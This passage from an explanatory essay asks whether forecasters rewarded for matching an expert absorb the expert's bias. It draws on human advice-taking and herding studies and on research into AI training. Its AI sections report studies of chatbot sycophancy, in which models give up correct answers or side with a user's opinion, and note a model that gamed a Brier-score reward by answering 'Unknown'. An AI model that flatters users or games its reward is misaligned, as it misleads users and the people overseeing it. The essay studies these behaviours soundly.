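In a second experiment, with 199 people, the adviser's help stopped after 60 samples, but those who had received it kept making the adviser's mistakes. These participants knew the rule for finding the right answer and were not trying to match the adviser, so forecasters who face harder questions and earn money for agreement have more reason to absorb an expert's bias. But the participants saw the advice before they answered, while forecasters must commit to an answer first, which gives them a chance to notice that they disagree.

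An adviser can influence people's judgments even when they usually keep their own answers after it disagrees. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They switched in only about a third of the cases where it disagreed, yet their own judgments became more biased.

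Most research on advice finds that people defer too little rather than too much. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards advice that seemed low-quality and 48% of the way towards advice that seemed high-quality. At those rates, someone who gives a water filter a 20% chance of working and hears 65% from an expert would move to about 34% or 42%. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that participants trusted themselves too much even when they learned the right answer after every trial, and so missed an average of 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

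Some forecasters would therefore be more accurate if they deferred more. But practice on verdicts could make them defer equally on questions the expert is good at and questions the expert is bad at, since they can't tell the two apart from verdicts alone.

### Do professional forecasters copy one another?

Economists have looked for a similar problem, called herding, among professionals who can see one another's forecasts. It is hard to measure because people who react to the same news also move together. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts up to 2024 for nine currencies, most of which had an average of 40 to 50 forecasters. Comparing each forecaster's revisions with the current average forecast suggested herding in 86% of cases, but using the previous average reduced this to 44%. A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor its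 opposite, in which forecasters exaggerate their differences, in 51% of cases. Most of the rest pointed to exaggeration.

Other studies also find both herding and exaggeration. Clements (2015), in *Do US macroeconomic forecasters exaggerate their differences*, found that forecasters exaggerated their differences when predicting American growth and inflation, except at the shortest horizon, where they herded. *Do financial analysts herd* reports strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to keep their forecasts of company earnings close together. Its test assumes that as a group grows, forecasts cluster more tightly if forecasters want to match one another and spread further apart if they want to stand out. *Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) warns that ordinary differences between forecasters, or errors in reporting, can make these tests contradict one another.

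This is some reassurance that people do not imitate each other automatically. But a bank's currency forecaster can attract clients by being right when everyone else was wrong, while someone paid to predict a verdict gains nothing by departing from it. Rewarding disagreement is also risky, because forecasters of a business survey index who exaggerated their differences made larger errors, according to *Herding and Anchoring in Macroeconomic Forecasts*.

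### AI models trained on human approval

AI models are a useful comparison because developers train some on people's judgments and others on events. The best-known fault of chatbots trained on people's judgments is sycophancy, or agreeing with the user even when that makes the answer less accurate. The usual explanation is that human raters like answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences teaches the model to agree.

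Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. A base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to produce answers that raters, or software used in their place, would choose. The researchers measured how often each version gave up a correct answer when the user argued, how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, and how often its personal advice was too flattering or too indirect. The table shows averages for the three models.

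| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Gives overly supportive advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning, which came earlier, produced most of the increase in agreement with opinions and nearly all of the increase in supportive advice. This weakens the case against training on human approval, but not the case against training by imitation. A model that learns to reproduce example answers arguably resembles a forecaster who copies an expert more than a model that learns to please raters does.

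The results also depend on how the user applies pressure. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of models from five families. Even base models shifted towards an answer suggested alongside the question, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

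Again, preference training did not always increase deference. In one model family, deference was most common after supervised fine-tuning and fell with preference training, while in another it rose at each stage. When the user named a different answer, several released models changed their firmest answers almost as often as their weakest, which suggests that they were complying rather than weighing evidence.

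Yao and colleagues also found that counting changed answers can be misleading, because a model that starts out very confident may keep its answer even when the suggestion moves its probabilities a long way. The same is true of people, so an experiment on deference should measure how far forecasters' own probabilities move towards the expert's, as well as how often they change their answers.

Human preferences reward agreement to some extent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of people's choices between chatbot answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the difference was often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Raters who can recognise a valid claim do less harm than the usual explanation implies.

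Image recognition and similar tasks provide a clearer example of software copying its judges' mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found wrong labels in ten widely used collections of test data. On the mislabelled items, more powerful models matched the original labels more often than simpler models, but matched the corrected labels less often. In an experiment with human forecasters, researchers would look for the same pattern on the claims that the expert got wrong.

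### AI models trained on events

Models can also learn from the outcomes of events. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) turned news articles published up to April 2025 into about 52,000 questions with known answers, mostly names of people or places. They trained a small language model to give the most likely answer and the probability that it was right. The model became more accurate and better calibrated on later events. Its calibration also improved on three tests unrelated to forecasting: SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro (both difficult academic questions).

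The results depended on how Chandak and colleagues rewarded the model. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model's probabilities scored worse than if it had always reported zero confidence. When they used only a version of the Brier score, the model avoided risk by answering "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Rewarding both worked best and cut these non-answers to about 4%. The trained model's long-term forecasts were more consistent overall than before training, but its forecasts for a question and its opposite were less consistent with each other.

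Other researchers have had similar success with forecasting itself. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search for evidence. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and it learned to make fewer searches.

Training a model to be calibrated on one subject may not make it calibrated on others. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) used a Brier reward to train a model on trivia, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 42 percentage points to 16. On school mathematics problems, the gap was 33 points, compared with 32 before training. A different reward, based on a measure of the model's uncertainty, reduced the gap in mathematics to 3 points.

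*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Levy trained small models to predict the market price, in effect the collective judgment of traders, on 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions. After training, the smallest model's forecasts were closer to the market's than those of the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Levy trained models on actual outcomes instead, they ended up answering 50% to every question.

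This may be because single outcomes are too noisy to learn from when examples are few, as they were in an arithmetic experiment by Levy. The problems had answers between 25 and 75, and a model that learned from the exact answers got about 75% of them right. Another model was given only a random yes or no for each problem, with a 70% chance of yes if the answer was 70. It got about 65% right, no better than a model rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly.

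This does not show that verdicts make better forecasters. Levy scored the models trained on prices by how close they came to the market, not by what happened. The models trained on outcomes also had different questions and a different source of information. In an October 2026 note, Levy adds that a training step later research linked to overconfidence weakens the results for outcomes. Chandak and colleagues left that step out and used far more questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that it is hard for a model trained only on market forecasts to surpass the market, just as it is hard for a forecaster who learns only from an expert to correct the expert.

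These results fit the idea that learning from people teaches agreement while learning from events teaches calibration, but they are not a controlled test of it. The models trained on approval differ from those trained on events in size, data and tasks. Researchers measured sycophancy in the models trained on approval and calibration in those trained on events, so nobody knows whether training on events makes a model less sycophantic. Chatbot raters are also rarely experts who have spent days on a question, and a chatbot learns to please its raters rather than to state the probability that they will approve.

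A controlled test would be much easier to run on models than on people. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same resolved questions, one to predict what forecasters or traders believed at the time and the other to predict what happened. Both would then answer new questions, including some that the forecasters got wrong. The test would probably cost a few thousand dollars, since Chandak and colleagues' final training run took about 1,000 hours on a single advanced chip.

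### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to warn forecasters that the expert makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with the same task of classifying tissue samples. Telling participants that the system was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time, though the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced the mistakes that people carried over into later work, but they still made more errors than people who had worked without the biased adviser. An organiser who has measured an expert's error rate should therefore tell forecasters how often the expert is wrong rather than how often the expert is right.

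Another remedy is to mix in questions with known answers and score those against the truth. The effect on the forecasts may be smaller than it sounds. Suppose the forecaster in the water-filter example, who believes 20% but expects a verdict of 65%, knows that one question in five has a known answer but not which. With a squared penalty, the best single report is

0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 20% = 56%,

which is still much closer to the verdict than to the forecaster's own belief. If forecasters can recognise the questions with known answers, they will be honest on those and predict the expert on the rest.

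Developers already use such mixtures to train software. *Advancing Event Forecasting* describes a method that counted any forecast between 60% and 75% as correct if the market forecast was 60% and the event happened. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) gives market forecasts some weight when companies announce a merger, and reduces that weight to zero as the result approaches. Mixing is practical for software, but nobody seems to have tested whether it stops people from absorbing an expert's errors.

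The mixture works better if the organiser also asks forecasters for two numbers on every question, their own belief and their prediction of the expert's verdict. The organiser can then score the belief against the truth where it is known, and the prediction against the verdict where the expert gives one. Forecasters who cannot tell which questions have known answers score best by reporting both numbers honestly, and the feedback separates errors about the truth from errors about the expert. Crowd methods that collect similar pairs of answers have had some success at finding the right answer, but those experiments did not test whether the practice protects people's own judgment.

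The questions with known answers also have to resemble the others. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) deals with cases where this is difficult because the outcome is known only if an expert decided to investigate. If an organiser uses only claims that the expert thought worth checking, forecasters never learn about the good ones that the expert dismissed.

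Using several experts who disagree would show forecasters that a verdict is not the same as the truth. Forecasters who had to predict each expert by name would also need to understand what the experts disagree about. Averaging the experts' verdicts reduces bias, but less so when they share more of it. If four experts each have a typical bias of 10 points and their biases are unrelated, the bias of their average is typically 5 points. If 8 of the 10 points come from a shared source, such as the same training, the average still has a bias of about 8.5 points. (The shared and individual parts combine as squares, so the individual part is 6 points.) Four experts from different fields would therefore help more than four colleagues. This remedy also seems untested as a way to prevent deference.

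The last option is to hold back part of the payment until someone judges the question again, perhaps five years later and with better evidence. Forecasters would then have a reason to anticipate mistakes that the expert will eventually correct. Van Nostrand's second look at her claims checked her consistency, and no one has tried Hanson's proposal to have later historians judge earlier ones. If the same expert gives both verdicts, a lasting bias will affect both, and the expert may be reluctant to admit the first mistake. A new judge who has not seen the first verdict would be better, though forecasters would have to wait years to learn anything from the result.
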